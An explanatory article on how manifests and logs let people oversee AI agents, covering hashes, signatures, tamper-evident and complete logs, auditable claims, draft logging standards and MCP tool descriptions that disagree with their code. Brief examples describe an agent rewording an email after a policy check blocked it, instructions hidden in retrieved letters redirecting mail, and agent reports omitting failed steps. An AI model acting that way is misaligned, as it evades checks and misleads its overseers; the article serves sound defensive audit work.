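# Manifests and logs for overseeing autonomous systems: how they work, how they fail, and how to check them

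## What manifests and logs are, and what an overseer uses them for

An autonomous system, such as a software agent that handles correspondence or one that writes and runs code, acts with little human direction between steps. The people responsible for such a system oversee it largely through two machine-readable records. A manifest lists the system's declared components, instructions, tools and permissions. A log is a time-ordered record of events, which software writes while the system runs. Overseers read the manifest to decide whether to let the system run, and the log to notice problems and work out afterwards what happened. Either record can contain errors that aren't apparent from reading it.

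### An office agent and its records

Suppose an accounting firm runs an agent that reads one client's files and emails documents on request. The agent consists of a language model, a page of written instructions and two tools. Its manifest might look like this (the firm, the names and the values are invented):

```json
{
  "agent": "office-agent",
  "version": "3.2",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09",
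  "instructions_sha256": "7be1...c4",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "read_file", "folder": "/clients/harlow/"},
    {"name": "send_email", "recipients": "any", "human_approval": true}
  ],
  "approved_by": "j.osei",
  "approved_on": "2026-10-01"
}
```

A manager can see from this that the agent may open files in a single folder and may email anyone in the world, provided a person approves each message. The odd-looking value after "instructions_sha256" is a hash, a short fingerprint of the instructions. Two weeks later the agent sends a document, and the log gains an entry:

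```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-14T09:31:07Z",
  "run": "r-0412",
  "step": 17,
  "agent": "office-agent/3.2",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "to": "accounts@harlow.example",
  "attachment_sha256": "d20a...91",
  "approval": {"by": "j.osei", "time": "2026-10-14T09:30:52Z"},
  "result": "accepted by mail server"
}
```

According to the entry, the agent emailed one attachment to the client at step 17 of a run, fifteen seconds after Osei approved the message.

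A language model only produces text, including requests to use tools. The software around it, called the harness, runs the agent, passes each request to the right tool, returns the result and usually writes the log. The firm that runs the agent normally controls the harness too, so the firm being overseen often produces the evidence used to check it.

In the test procedure in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), for example, the test software loads the task and the catalogue of tools, then launches a harness. It streams each of the agent's actions into an append-only trace, a log that accepts new entries but no edits. Checks on access and task completion begin only after the run has ended, and the agent never sees the scoring. The researchers keep the trace and the final state of the workspace so they can judge a run again without rerunning the agent.

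An audit trail is a log that someone keeps so that another person can later reconstruct and check what happened. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as any chronological record of system activities. One of its definitions of *audit trail* also requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events around an operation, from start to result. A file that contained only the line "email sent" would be a log but a poor audit trail, because nobody could recover from it what the agent sent, or to whom.

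### Before, during and after a run

An overseer can find out different things before, during and after a run, because the available evidence differs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, separates these three stages. Before a run, the auditor has only the declared configuration and can ask whether the agent has more privileges than its task needs. During the run, the auditor has a partial log and can ask whether the run is heading for failure. Afterwards, the auditor has the whole log and can ask whether the agent failed, at which step, and from what kind of fault.

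A manifest is therefore evidence of what a system could do, and a log is evidence of what it did. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the invented example of a law-firm agent whose manifest places no limit on the addresses it may email, although its task involves one outside lawyer. The manifest establishes that the agent could write to anybody, but not whether every email in March had proper approval, because it contains no record of emails. The accounting firm's manifest has the same weakness in the word "any", and an overseer could object to it before the agent had sent a message.

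Even with the right record, an overseer's question can be hard to answer. In one *CatchBench* test, auditing methods read the complete logs of 126 failed runs and tried to identify the step that went wrong. The best method ranked the faulty step first in 45% of runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. Manifests were also hard to audit. Across 1,187 configurations, a crude rule that flagged every permission as excessive scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, and the best method reached only about 0.70. Zhao and colleagues point out that a thin record and a weak method produce the same low score, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong has to ask whether the record was too thin or the method too weak.

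### Why overseers depend on records

Most of what agents do happens without anyone watching. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four instructions, or roughly forty actions, so an office with fifty such sessions a day would generate about two thousand actions. These figures exclude non-interactive use, where no person is present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

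A firm can have the agent stop and ask for approval, as the accounting firm does for email. This works for a few important actions, but people who face many such prompts start to approve them without reading. A later investigator can learn of those approvals only from the log.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later the recipient complains that the email contained confidential material. The company now has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues judge that most deployed agent systems leave investigators unable to answer these questions with confidence. They use "auditability" to mean that a system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to answer them. Auditing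 is the use of that evidence, and its goal is accountability, the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. They argue that a company cannot supply auditability after the incident, because it cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Most methods for making records trustworthy depend on two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, takes data of any length, from one word to a whole disk, and computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins with 185f8db3. Two different files could share a hash, but if the hash function is sound, nobody can find such a pair in practice.

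These strings are mainly used to detect whether a message has changed since someone computed its hash, according to *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, a US federal standard (Dang, 2012). The accounting firm can check its agent's instructions this way by computing the hash of the text now in use and comparing it with the value in the manifest. If the two match, the text is exactly what Osei approved. A match doesn't show whether the instructions are sensible or who wrote them. The check also works only if the reference value is protected, because someone who can replace both the instructions and the manifest can make the hashes match.

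A digital signature also links a manifest to a person or organisation. The signer holds a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. To sign a manifest, the signer's software computes the manifest's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the manifest, the signature and the public key can then check that the manifest hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signature was made with the matching private key.

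A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved particular data. An auditor needs other evidence that the key belongs to Osei and that nobody has stolen it. The signature also doesn't prove that the content is true. If Osei signs a manifest that limits the agent's email to one client, but the mail tool accepts any address, the signature will still verify. RFC Editor's *RFC 9943*, a specification for publishing signed statements about software in an append-only public record, states, "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." Under that scheme, several issuers may sign conflicting statements about the same program, and the reader has to choose whom to trust. The signature links a false statement to an identifiable key, and the key's holder cannot easily disown the statement later.

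### Where record and reality part

There are four places at which the records can come apart from the system they describe.

A manifest may misdescribe the system from the start, because someone copied an old permission list or knowingly declared a false one. It can still look correct to an auditor, and may even have a valid signature. The auditor can find the error only by comparing the manifest with the system itself, for instance by having the system try, in a test environment, to email an address outside the declared list.

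A manifest can also be accurate on the day of approval but become outdated when the system changes. A supplier might update the model without changing its name, or rewrite the tool description given to the agent. A change like this is silent if nobody discloses it to the people who approved or oversee the system. The approved manifest's hash will still match because the manifest itself hasn't changed. Someone can detect the change only by fingerprinting the components now running and comparing them with the approved ones.

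A person with administrator rights could later change the recipient in the log's October entry, and the edited line would look like any other. Zhao lists being tamper-proof, meaning that nobody could alter the log at all, among the properties no audit evidence can establish, though vendors sometimes claim it for their logs. People can still change a tamper-evident log, but a later check will detect that they did. The usual construction is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, together with a summary that an outside party holds. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

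Finally, the event may never have reached the log, and a log with a missing entry can look exactly like one from a run in which the event never happened. In the email scenario of Nian and colleagues, the log might contain the database query and the final message but omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, which the agent then reworded and tried again. Every entry would be true, but the auditor could not tell whether the agent had followed the rules or tried to get around them.

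These last two failures damage a log's integrity and completeness. A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the harness wrote them, and hashes and signatures can give good evidence of that. A log is complete if it contains every event it should. Hashes and signatures over the entries don't help show completeness, because an event that nobody recorded has no entry to hash or sign.

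Zhao works through a case in which a log has one of the two properties but may lack the other. A firm hands over an agent's log for March; the entries form an unbroken chain and the signatures verify. The mail gateway, which keeps its own record outside the agent's control, lists four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the log lists only three. The log alone would not have revealed this discrepancy. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that the harness does not record, the log may have dropped an entry, or a member of staff may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows who sent the message.

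### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

Expectations about these records are starting to converge. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a May 2026 meeting and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of its ten principles is auditability, defined as the requirement that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. The document is not binding, but it draws on binding rules such as the record-keeping article of the EU's AI Act.

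It divides the work between developers, the companies that build agents, and deployers, the companies that put them to use. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logging should also capture reasoning traces, which show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. End users should get an interface for inspecting what the agent did for them. Deployers, such as the accounting firm, should adapt the logging to their circumstances, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident, and set up log monitoring and alerts for use when incidents occur. When several agents work together, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them has to keep the audit trails coherent across agents and organisations.

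The requested reasoning traces need to be read with some caution, because Anthropic research cited elsewhere in the companion report found that such traces do not always faithfully reflect the model's underlying reasoning. A logged trace is good evidence of the text the model produced before acting, but weaker evidence of why it acted.

The practical guidance under auditability covers alteration of the log but does not recommend keeping a second record of the same events to check that the log is complete. A deployer could therefore follow all of the guidance and still have a log with an email missing. The closest recommendation is under a different principle, runtime assurance, where the contributors want continuous monitoring to run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reporting.

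## Deciding what the records must settle and which fields to log

The Singapore Consensus gives developers a general list of things to log: inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes. A firm could log all of these and still be unable to answer a client's later question, because a necessary detail is missing or because only the team under suspicion can supply the record. Choosing the fields is easier after deciding which claims the records must settle.

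### Turning a statement into a claim someone can check

Companies tend to describe their agents in sentences like "our agent is safe" or "a person approves every external email". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues adapt a test from professional assurance work. Before agreeing to check a company's statement, an auditor asks whether there are suitable criteria for judging it and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. By this test, a claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things:

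- the policy that the agent's actions should meet, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which fixes how the records lead to a verdict

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it fails whatever the logs contain. The sentence about emails is more concrete, but it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which months it covers or where to find the approvals. The researchers rewrite it for an invented firm roughly as follows: between 1 and 31 March 2026, each email that the agent sent outside the firm with a file attached complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

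Under policy P-7's definition of approval, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email. A grant is a permission that a separate program, called an authorization server, issues and records. It must include the recipient and the hash of the attachment. A person can approve several documents for the same recipient in one grant, but a grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't count. The auditor needs three records, each written by a different system: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass. The decision rule is to check that each delivery in the gateway's March log has a matching valid grant.

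The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and covers only one month and one version of the policy. A client who has heard that "a person approves every external email" may be disappointed, but will know what a favourable verdict covers. Even all three records together cannot settle some questions, such as what the approver understood when approving and who is legally responsible.

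Writing the claim out also shows which fields to log. To check this one, the records must contain the recipient, the attachment's hash, the approver's identity, the times of approval and sending, and an identifier shared by all three logs so that an auditor can match their entries. Other claims need other fields. For "the deployed agent is the one we documented", Zhao and colleagues want each run's log to identify the model and the versions of the tool definitions and of controls such as the approval step. A log designed only for the email claim could omit all of these.

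They advise auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining any records. Otherwise, someone who has already seen an awkward email can dispute what "external" means.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

An audit of such a claim has three possible verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the required records show that at least one action in its scope violated the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

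Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One email shown to have gone out without approval contradicts the March claim, even if half of the month's other records are gone. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every email. But if the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the auditor may mistake a lost entry for a broken rule.

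Zhao and colleagues justify the third verdict with a short proof. Suppose an agent's log contains two emails, both properly approved. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and the harness never logged it. The log is identical in both histories, but the claim is true in the first and false in the second. Any rule based only on this log must give the same verdict for both, so "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". An auditor who reports "no violations found" here is telling the truth, but the client could easily take that to mean the claim is supported.

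The method is still a proposal. The researchers invented their cases for teaching, and nobody has yet tested the method by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and scoring the resulting verdicts.

### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible verdict on a single action has five parts, which they call dimensions, and that a record can lack any one of them while supplying the other four. They give each dimension two metrics.

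| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity: the average share of required fields that the log keeps for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The share of the run's phases that the log shows, and the total size of the missing ones |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The share of policies that the log can decide, and the delay between a violation and the moment the log reveals it |
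| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The share of actions with a full chain from the program that acted back to whoever first asked, and the average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Strength of protection on a four-level scale, and the time needed to verify it |

The phases in the second row are stretches of a run, such as a retry, an approval or a handover to another agent. Two metrics are necessary because a log that shows 90% of the phases might be missing a phase of one step or of a thousand. If a log lacks an approval phase, either the harness failed to record it or there was no approval. Nian and colleagues leave telling these cases apart as an open problem and suggest that harnesses may need to write a marker whenever a phase begins or ends.

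The integrity scale runs from no protection, through append-only storage and hash-chained entries, to signed entries that a third party can verify without relying on the original system. Good scores on the other four dimensions mean little if somebody could have rewritten the log.

### One missing field

Suppose the accounting firm's agent sends 10 emails in a morning, and 9 of them appear in the log. The firm has decided that it needs five fields to reconstruct an email: time, recipient, attachment hash, approver and result. The log keeps four of the five for each email it contains. Action coverage is 9/10, or 0.9. Record fidelity is the average share of needed fields kept for each logged email, which here is 4/5, or 0.8. The missing email doesn't lower fidelity because the average includes only logged emails. The log holds 36 of the 50 values the firm wanted, or 72%.

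These scores are the same whichever field is missing, but the consequences differ. If the log lacks the result, the firm can't tell which emails the server accepted, but it can still check every logged address against its policy. If the log lacks the recipient, the firm can't check any of the nine emails against a rule about recipients.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and let R be the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the log entries bearing on that rule. A recipient missing from the entry for an email, for example, may still be recoverable from the entry for its approval. The rule is decidable only if R contains every field in F. If one is missing, the answer is "undecidable", however many events the log contains. The proof follows directly from the definitions, and the researchers say the result isn't deep,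 but a designer can apply it before the system has run by writing out F for each rule and comparing it with the planned log format.

Coverage can't be calculated from the log alone. If an agent sent ten emails and the log contains nine, coverage is 0.9, but another record is needed to show that there was a tenth. Nian and colleagues also give no guidance on which scores are good enough, since that depends on the risks of the deployment. Their framework handles only rules that a machine can check from fields, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It doesn't cover a rule like "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", because whether an agent has broken that rule depends on the meaning of the text.

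Detailed logging need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the firm's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed entry with the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. In their own test of 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, a session of forty actions would take about a third of a second longer.

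The 8.3 milliseconds include extracting the arguments, sending them to the checking service, classifying the call and evaluating the policies, so any wait for a human reviewer would add to that. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which would delay users more than the logging itself. Nobody outside the group has replicated the results.

### Eight fields for each action

Once a firm knows its claims, it needs a format for the entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes one with eight fields that record each action from the model's request to its effects.

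| Field | Contents | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | What did the agent try to do? |
| Policy evaluation | The rules applied, their verdicts and the policy version | Which rule let the action through or stopped it? |
| Human approval | The approver, the prompt on the screen and the time | Who approved the action, and what did they see? |
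| Execution | The exact command or call that went to the tool | What actually ran? |
| Effects | The returned value, the change made or the error | What happened as a result? |
| Context provenance | Retrieved sources with their hashes, earlier tool outputs, and whether this was a test or a live environment | What was the agent working from, and where? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and add-ons | Which software took the action? |
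| Delegation provenance | The agent that made the request, the matching entry in its log, and the authority it passed on | Who asked for this, and were they entitled to? |

Intent and execution are separate fields because software between the model and the tool can change a request. If the model proposed the client's address but the call went to a different one, the investigator should check the harness or the tool wrapper before blaming the model.

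The accounting firm's log entry from October looks sparse by comparison. It has a single "to" value, so a reader can't tell whether that is the address the model asked for or the one the mail tool used. It records Osei's name and the time of approval, but not what Osei saw on the screen. It doesn't identify the policy in force or the client files the agent had read beforehand, which would matter if the client complained about a leak. The software appears only as "office-agent/3.2", a label somebody could leave unchanged while altering the program. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend that the approval field include a signature or token that ties the approver to that specific action, not just a name.

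Many fields will be empty in practice. When the researchers replayed five real runs of a coding agent, containing 38 events, they found no approvals or delegations. An empty approval field could mean that the action needed no approval or that nobody recorded one, so it would help if firms wrote "not required" in the first case.

Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. The researchers planted a failure in a synthetic log, in which an instruction hidden in a retrieved document misled an agent. A text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, and a search for the delegation returned 13, with only one correct match in each case. Queries on the structured fields returned only the correct entries. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the structured format because the researchers designed both the failures and the queries, and they tested the format against plain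 text logging rather than a mature audit product.

The format also includes cryptographic protection against later changes, but completeness is explicitly not a goal. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, however good the eight fields are.

### Draft standards and logging conventions

As of autumn 2026, there is no finished, widely adopted standard for what an agent's log should contain. Several drafts exist, and they differ in what an auditor could determine from a log that followed them.

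*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the draft closest to a complete log format. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's public listing shows it as an individual submission, without the backing of a working group. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif updates it.

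Every entry in Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the session, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry. One of the twelve, added in August, records whether the harness wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can record a block, but it can't prove that any check existed before the action ran. Sharif therefore requires the harness to log refusals, and decisions referred to a person, before the action would take place. In systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the system needs two entries, one for the authorisation and one for the result.

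The draft is less helpful on the content of actions. To protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and records a tool call's parameters only as a hash. The email's recipient is one of those parameters, so an auditor can't read the address from the log, but can confirm a match after obtaining the exact parameters from another source. The proposition of Nian and colleagues implies that a rule about recipients is undecidable from such a log alone. Sharif allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate, access-controlled system linked to the log by an identifier. For the email claim, that system would become one of the required records, so it would need a named writer and as much protection as the log.

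Sharif lists the regulations and standards that the format is meant to satisfy, but the list is worth checking. For example, the draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes, while the ISO project record that Zhao and colleagues cite gives its title as "AI system logging". That standard was at the final-draft stage in late August, and a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September.

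Zhao and colleagues examine another IETF draft, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). A working group has adopted it, so it has somewhat more standing than an individual submission, though it is still a work in progress. Its seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient. A firm that logged only these fields could have the same problem as in the accounting example. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual draft, covers logs that span several agents and was last updated in September.

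Many engineering teams will already be using OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data software emits for monitoring. Its conventions give fields common names so that different products can read the same data. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span is a timed record of one operation, such as a tool call. The operation's name is the only field that every tool-call span must have. The tool's name is recommended, while its arguments and results are opt-in and carry a warning about sensitive information. Instructions, user messages and model outputs are also off by default.

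These defaults suit engineers who want to know whether a system is slow or failing, and they keep clients' correspondence out of the monitoring database. But with them, an auditor could learn that the agent called the email tool at 09:31 but not whom it emailed. The tool-call fields also don't include an approver or a policy verdict. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere with its own access controls and putting a reference to it in the span. However, the document still listed a common format for these references as future work.

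OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that produced the response. A request might name "gpt-4" and the response "gpt-4-0613". An overseer who sees the second name change while the first stays the same could learn that the supplier has updated the model, provided the supplier reports the name accurately.

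These conventions are also still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that release 1.42.0 in June moved them to their own repository so the group responsible could revise them without waiting for the project's main releases. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still marked them as in development and had no official release. Older software should keep using its older version of the conventions by default, so two logs that both follow "OpenTelemetry" may use different field names. A firm that adopts the conventions should record which version it uses.

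The recipient of an email is a convenient test of all four formats:

| Format | Status in autumn 2026 | Can an auditor read the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Research prototype | Yes, if the operator discloses the entry's content |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Individual IETF draft | No, the log has only a hash of the parameters |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft | Not from the minimum fields |
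| OpenTelemetry | In development | Only if the firm opts in to logging arguments |

### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and the drafts and the Singapore Consensus differ on whether to keep it. The Consensus recommends including these traces in logs, which can save an investigator a lot of time. If the accounting agent emailed the wrong person, the tool call would contain the address, but the reasoning might show that the agent had copied it from an old letter in the client's folder. The investigator could then check the letter.

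Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the log and record only the action that the model proposed. They argue that reasoning traces vary too much between providers and model versions to be a stable record. Traces also raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may prohibit customers from logging them. Sharif takes a middle position and includes an optional hash of the reasoning. The hash can later confirm that a saved trace is the original, but it is useless if nobody saved the trace.

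Written reasoning isn't always faithful, as the Anthropic finding mentioned earlier shows, so an innocent-looking trace is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A trace that mentions a problem is more useful, because the investigator can then look for evidence of that problem in the other records.

An agent writes its own final report to the user and may leave out a step that failed. A harness that logs every tool result will still have an entry for the failure.

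A firm can use this by logging the agent's final report as an event and comparing it with errors from earlier in the run. If the accounting agent reports that it has sent the client "all the September statements", but the log contains a "file not found" error for one of them, a simple program can flag the run for a person to read. The report is good evidence of what the agent told the user, but the firm should use the tool results and the mail gateway's log to determine whether the agent sent the statements.

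Where contracts and privacy rules permit, a firm can also store reasoning traces apart from the main log, restrict who may read them and link them to the actions they preceded. It should avoid any decision rule that can't be applied without a trace. If the rule for the March claim depended on the agent's stated reason for sending an email, the firm would be relying on the agent's own account of what it wanted to check.

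## Writing a manifest and testing whether it is true

To check the claim that the deployed agent is the one documented, an auditor needs a manifest that covers everything that shapes the agent's behavior. The accounting firm's October manifest lists a model, two tools and a fingerprint of one page of instructions. Agents also take instructions from other sources, and anything the manifest omits can change without changing the manifest.

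### What to list

Nine kinds of item can instruct an AI agent or give it the means to act.

| Item | What it is | In the October manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model that writes the agent's text | A name, which the supplier controls |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives in every run | A hash |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and argument format of each tool | Names only |
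| Installed skills | Packaged instructions, sometimes with scripts, for particular tasks | Nothing |
| Memory | Notes that the agent saved in earlier runs | Nothing |
| Retrieved text | Files, emails and web pages that the agent reads during a run | One folder |
| Remote settings | Values that the harness fetches from a server | Nothing |
| Permissions | The folders, addresses and accounts open to the agent | One folder, any recipient |
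| Approval rules | Which actions need a person's consent, and whose | A yes/no value for email |

Retrieved text belongs on the list because language models can't reliably tell information from commands. If a letter in the client's folder contains "send all future statements to this address", the agent may act on it. Remote settings belong there too, because the human approval step described in the manifest offers little protection if someone at the supplier can switch it off from a server.

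The firm can hash the system prompt, tool definitions and skills in advance, but it can't hash next week's letters. For memory and retrieved text, the manifest can declare where the text comes from and who can write there, and the log can record hashes of what the agent read. A fuller manifest might look like this (the file-reading tool is missing to save space):

```json
{
  "agent": "office-agent",
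  "version": "3.3",
  "model": {"supplier": "Example AI", "name": "example-model-2026-09"},
  "instructions_sha256": "7be1...c4",
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "send_email",
      "definition_sha256": "91fa...3e",
      "code_sha256": "c05d...b8",
      "recipients": ["accounts@harlow.example"],
      "human_approval": {"when": "every message", "approvers": ["j.osei"]}
    }
  ],
  "skills": [],
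  "memory": {"folder": "/agent/notes/", "writers": ["office-agent"]},
  "retrieved_text": {"folder": "/clients/harlow/", "writers": ["staff", "client"]},
  "remote_settings": {"source": "settings.example", "can_change": ["model"]}
}
```

The list after "skills" is deliberately left empty to declare that the agent has no installed skills, which a checker can test. Leaving the line out would be as ambiguous as an empty approval field in a log.

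### What the common formats cover

No common format has a place for all nine items, because each format was first designed for a different purpose. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components with their versions, suppliers, licences and hashes. Both have since added entries for AI models and datasets, so they can also be used for an AI bill of materials. They are well suited to describing the harness, its libraries and the model. A firm can include its system prompt as a file with a hash, but a list of components doesn't specify what the agent may do with them.

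The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that servers use to offer tools to AI agents. Each server supplies a list of its tools, which the model uses to choose between them. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the definitions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers on GitHub. Every tool had the required name, description and argument format, but only 325 had the optional annotations that can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. About 65% of the descriptions gave just the tool's basic function, and 7% mentioned security restrictions or limits on access. The researchers excluded servers that generate their tool definitions while running, which would be the hardest to describe in a manifest.

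An agent card is a short profile that an agent publishes for other agents under the Agent2Agent protocol. It gives the agent's name, its address, the tasks it offers and how to authenticate. The card lists these tasks as "skills", which here means advertised services, not the installed instruction packages in the table above. A client's agent could learn from the card that the accounting agent sends statements, but not which instructions it follows to send them.

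NIST is drafting a standard for AI documentation that could have filled some of these gaps. The July 2026 draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight main fields, on topics such as intended use, training and evaluation. The basic version requires only one of them, which must give readers enough information to tell whether a given model is the one described.

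The draft leaves whole AI systems to future work because NIST considers documentation practices at that level less mature. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so a filter that screens the model's output before a user sees it is out of scope. In a note to reviewers, Amironesei and Dunietz explain that NIST found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and exclude others.

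That is a fair reason for a cautious first standard, but the draft leaves out most of what an overseer of agents needs. The accounting firm could follow it exactly and publish an accurate document about its model without mentioning the mail tool, the system prompt or the approval step. When the draft was still an outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked NIST for clearer guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. In September 2026, Zhao proposed a smaller addition, documenting the tool definitions that belong with each version of the model.

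ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a final draft to a standards body as a proposal for a voluntary standard. The table shows where, if anywhere, each item goes in each format.

| Item | SPDX and CycloneDX | MCP tool list | Agent card | NIST AI 300-1 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
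| Model version | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| System prompt | Only as an added file | No | No | No |
| Tool definitions | The tools' code, as packages | Yes | No | No |
| Installed skills | Only as added files | No | Advertised tasks only | No |
| Memory and retrieved text | Fixed datasets only | No | No | Training and evaluation data only |
| Remote settings | No | No | No | No |
| Permissions | No | Partly, through argument formats and annotations | How callers authenticate | No |
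| Approval rules | No | No | No | No |

A firm could use a bill of materials for the software and model, attach the MCP tool list, and write the remaining items in its own format. The permissions and approval rules, which an overseer is likely to care about most, would then follow no shared standard.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

A program can check that a manifest has all the required fields in the right format, but neither that check nor a valid signature proves that the manifest is true. A manifest can be false even if nobody lied, because a developer may have described a feature before writing it, or changed the code and forgotten to update the description.

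MCP has the same weakness. The protocol doesn't verify that a tool's description matches its code, and the model receives only the description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two differ. They took 2,214 servers written in Python, the most widely used language for MCP servers, from an earlier collection of public marketplaces. Of the servers' 19,200 tools, 17,030 had a description to check.

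The researchers define a mismatch in terms of functions (what the tool is for) and effects (what running it changes, consumes or discloses). A tool is inconsistent if

`claimed functions ≠ actual functions`, or `actual effects` are not all among the `declared effects`.

The declared functions have to match the tool's actual functions exactly, so a description that lists a function the tool lacks is wrong. The tool's actual effects only have to be among the declared ones, so a description can list a file change that never happens and still be consistent about effects.

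The detector, DCIChecker, collects a tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls (down to three levels), and any calls that access sensitive resources such as files, the network or stored passwords. It gives this code and the tool's description to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate prompts, once to ask whether they are consistent and once to ask whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it prompts the model a third time to weigh both explanations and decide.

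The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false positives.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of those with a description. It flagged at least one tool on 35% of the servers. Only 183 servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools, so a buyer who finds several mismatches on one server has good reason to examine the rest of its tools.

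About three quarters of the mismatches concerned a tool's function. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that included something missing from the code. For example, one tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as requiring a user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. Another tool was described as giving weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Some descriptions were too vague to test, such as "Process some data."

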